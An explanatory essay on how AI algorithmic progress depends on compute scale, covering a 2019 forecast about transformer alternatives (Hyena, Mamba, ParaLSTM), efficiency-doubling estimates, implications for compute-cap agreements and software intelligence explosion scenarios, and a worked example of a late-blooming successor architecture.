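This disagreement once led to a numerical forecast. On 31 December 2019, a blogger published an essay arguing that GPT-2's fluency was important evidence about language, and that the transformer was a real advance in how networks represent it. A commenter replied that transformers simply assume less about the data than CNNs do. The commenter estimated about an 80 per cent chance of matching the best language models of the day within three years without transformers, for example with "something built of CNNs and LSTMs" and better training methods.

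The blogger disagreed, arguing that researchers had tried to do that for years before the transformer appeared and now had less reason to keep trying. About a year later, however, the blogger had moved towards the commenter's position. OpenAI's scaling papers of 2020 made it seem more plausible that LSTMs would behave like GPT-2 if they had far more data and compute. The papers also showed that transformers work well on images, video and mathematics, which suggested that the architecture was not especially suited to language.

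Neither inference is very strong. Kaplan and colleagues' LSTMs fell behind the transformers as the context grew, which suggests the opposite. The success of transformers on images shows that they are versatile, but not that other architectures would have done equally well on text.

The three years ended around the start of 2023. On a strict reading, a network made only of convolutions and LSTMs had to match the best models of early 2020 across the usual language tests by then. None appears to have done so. In Tay and colleagues' 2022 experiment, the largest model with lightweight convolutions scored well below the transformer of the same class on GLUE. Even that model kept some attention between its encoder and decoder.

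On a loose reading, which allows any network without attention and compares only the loss, the forecast came true late. Hyena, published in 2023, almost matched a transformer's perplexity at 355 million parameters, though the largest GPT-2 had 1.5 billion. Mamba followed in December 2023, and its 2.8-billion-parameter version had a slightly lower perplexity than a transformer of the same size. Mamba combines short convolutions with a gated linear recurrence, so it is debatable whether it counts as "built of CNNs and LSTMs".

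ParaLSTM, the closest match to the commenter's wording, came in 2025, more than two years after the deadline. It uses LSTM-style cells, short convolutions and a new training method, and at 7 billion parameters it had a lower perplexity than a comparable transformer.

The strict failure is weaker evidence about architecture than it seems, because it also reflects how few researchers were still working on alternatives, as the blogger had expected. The loose success supports the view that architectures are interchangeable, but only for average loss. Mamba, for example, still does much worse than transformers at looking up names in a phone book.

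### How scale-dependent gains change the measured rate of progress

Forecasters also have to estimate how quickly algorithms will improve, but past rates are hard to interpret when gains depend on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses Gundlach and colleagues' results to explore the consequences. From 2017 to 2025, with compute growing as it actually did, algorithms became 21,400 times more efficient, doubling in efficiency about every 7 months. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, the gain is only 155 times, or a doubling about every 13 months.

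These figures seem to come from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' study. Forethought puts the transformer's advantage over the LSTM at 2017 compute levels at 91 times, compared with 77 in the revised version. The revised total is also much lower, at 3,360 times for a 2023 budget. The contrast between growing and fixed compute depends on the LSTM's uncertain exponent, but not on the exact totals.

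Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from one invention, the transformer. In the revised fits, switching from LSTMs to 2017-style transformers gives a gain of about 60 times for a transformer trained with 10^18 FLOP. If that figure is right, all other improvements together gave a gain of only about 2.5 times in eight years, which is a doubling time of six years.

The measured rate also depends on the budget. The next table uses the revised fits to estimate the gain from the same invention at four budgets, spread evenly over the eight years from 2017 to 2025. All rows except the first extrapolate far beyond the experiments.

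| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | Gain over the LSTM | Apparent doubling time of efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 14 times | 25 months |
| 10^18 | 60 times | 16 months |
| 10^20 | 280 times | 12 months |
| 10^22 | 1,300 times | 9 months |

The pace of invention is the same in every row, so a forecaster who interprets the last row as a steady flow of new ideas will expect too much progress after compute stops growing.

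Scale-dependent gains also fit poorly with the formula that Whitfill and colleagues use, which separates the algorithmic multiplier from training compute. If an LSTM is the baseline, each tenfold increase in a transformer's compute is equivalent to about a 21-fold increase in the LSTM's. The extra factor of 2.1 would count as algorithmic progress, even though the developer only added compute. The conclusion that slower compute growth means slower progress would still hold after correcting for this, and might become stronger.

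Forethought argues that scale dependence may be even more important than Gundlach and colleagues estimated. Gundlach and colleagues treat mixtures of experts as a constant twofold gain, but two other studies found that the gain grows with compute. The two studies' estimates of its size differ widely, with one finding a sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP and the other a 20-fold gain at 10^20 FLOP.

Pretraining loss is also only part of what forecasters care about. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems whose answers a program can check. The model must already solve some of the problems, or there is no success to reinforce, so the method probably works better at larger scales. Forethought considers this likely but finds no conclusive evidence, and nobody has measured how the gain changes with compute. Some gains may shrink as compute grows.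 One paper Forethought cites claims that filtering the training data helps at small budgets and hurts at large ones.

### Forecasts and limits when compute is fixed

Some forecasters expect AI systems to take over AI research and improve algorithms very quickly without any growth in compute, a scenario called a software intelligence explosion. Algorithmic gains that depend on scale could make this scenario seem either less or more likely.

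The simplest inference is that it is less likely, because past progress at fixed compute was slower than the headline rate, and future progress at fixed compute should be slower too.

But the past may also be a poor guide. If each range of compute has its own useful algorithms, the improvements available at 10^18 FLOP are weak evidence about those available at 10^27 or 10^32. A software intelligence explosion that began at a much larger scale might find many improvements that nobody could have noticed before. Forethought leaves the overall direction open. The first inference at least rests on measurements, though uncertain ones, while the second mostly widens the range of possible outcomes.

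One proposed international agreement would limit training runs to 10^24 FLOP. Its drafters also want to restrict research on algorithms, partly because they estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, eight years of research would make a run at the limit as effective as one about 6,600 times larger today. If algorithmic efficiency instead doubled every 13 months, the figure would be about 170 times. At this slower rate, a cap on compute would stay effective for longer than the drafters assumed, and the case for restricting research would be weaker.

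But the 13-month figure applies at 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of the proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP. As the table shows, the same invention can help far more at a larger compute budget, so progress under the cap could be much faster than the figure suggests. The argument is stronger for gains that appear only above the cap, because developers who obey it would never benefit from them.

The opposite policy looks harder to carry out. In the *AI 2040* scenario, for example, training runs grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035 while algorithmic progress slows. Forethought doubts that anyone could hold back scale-dependent improvements then, because their advantage becomes more obvious as compute grows. If nobody had discovered the transformer until 2026, even a badly built one might have been 100 times as compute-efficient as an LSTM, compared with 1,000 times for a good one, and researchers would almost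 certainly have noticed.

### A successor that small tests would miss

The transformer was easy to recognise partly because it already beat the LSTM at small compute budgets. Gundlach and colleagues' fitted curves for the two cross at about 10^13 FLOP, far less compute than any serious language model used, even in 2017. A future architecture might perform worse at small budgets but improve faster with compute. Rankings have changed with scale before, both among Tay and colleagues' text models and between CNNs and vision transformers.

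Suppose that the current design has an exponent of 0.093, like the modern transformer in Gundlach and colleagues' experiment, and a new one has an exponent of 0.103. Both have the same irreducible loss. To match the current design's loss at 10^19 FLOP, the new one needs twice the compute. If *x* is the compute in units of 10^19 FLOP, the two removable losses are equal when:

x^(−0.093) = (x/2)^(−0.103)

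Taking logarithms gives x = 2^(0.103/0.010) = 2^10.3, or about 1,300. The new design catches up only at about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The table shows how much compute it needs at other scales.

| Compute used by the current design (FLOP) | Compute the new design needs for the same loss |
|---|---|
| 10^19 | 2.0 times as much |
| 10^20 | 1.6 times |
| 10^21 | 1.3 times |
| 10^22 | 1.02 times |
| 10^24 | 0.65 times |
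| 10^26 | 0.42 times |

A team that compared the two designs at any single budget up to 10^21 FLOP would reject the new one. The crossover point also depends heavily on the starting disadvantage. If the new design needed 1.5 times as much compute as the established one at 10^19 FLOP, it would catch up after a 65-fold increase in compute. If it needed three times as much, it would catch up only after an increase of about 82,000-fold. A new architecture has usually had less tuning than the established one, so its measured disadvantage is probably larger than its true disadvantage.

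The trend in the second column is a way to find such a design with less compute. A fall from 2.0 to 1.6 to 1.3 suggests that the curves will cross, and the new design's three runs together take only about a tenth of the compute needed to reach the crossover. But at around 10^19 FLOP, the difference between the exponents changes the gap in loss by only about 0.03 for each tenfold increase in compute. Slightly worse tuning of the larger models could therefore hide the trend, and slightly worse tuning of the smallest could create a false one.

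Forethought's argument that more compute makes better algorithms obvious is less convincing for a successor of this kind. Even at 10^26 FLOP, the successor would reduce the compute needed by only a factor of 2.4, a small fraction of the reduction that the fitted curves imply for the transformer over the LSTM. Developers would also have to spend heavily on a design that had performed worse in every earlier comparison.

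A successor also doesn't have to come from the current line of research. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* points out that nobody expected diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step, to become the leading method of image generation. A forecast based on the current design's curve can't account for such a change. In the worked example, the forecast would be accurate up to about 10^22 FLOP and then increasingly pessimistic, because developers who switched designs would get the same loss with less compute.
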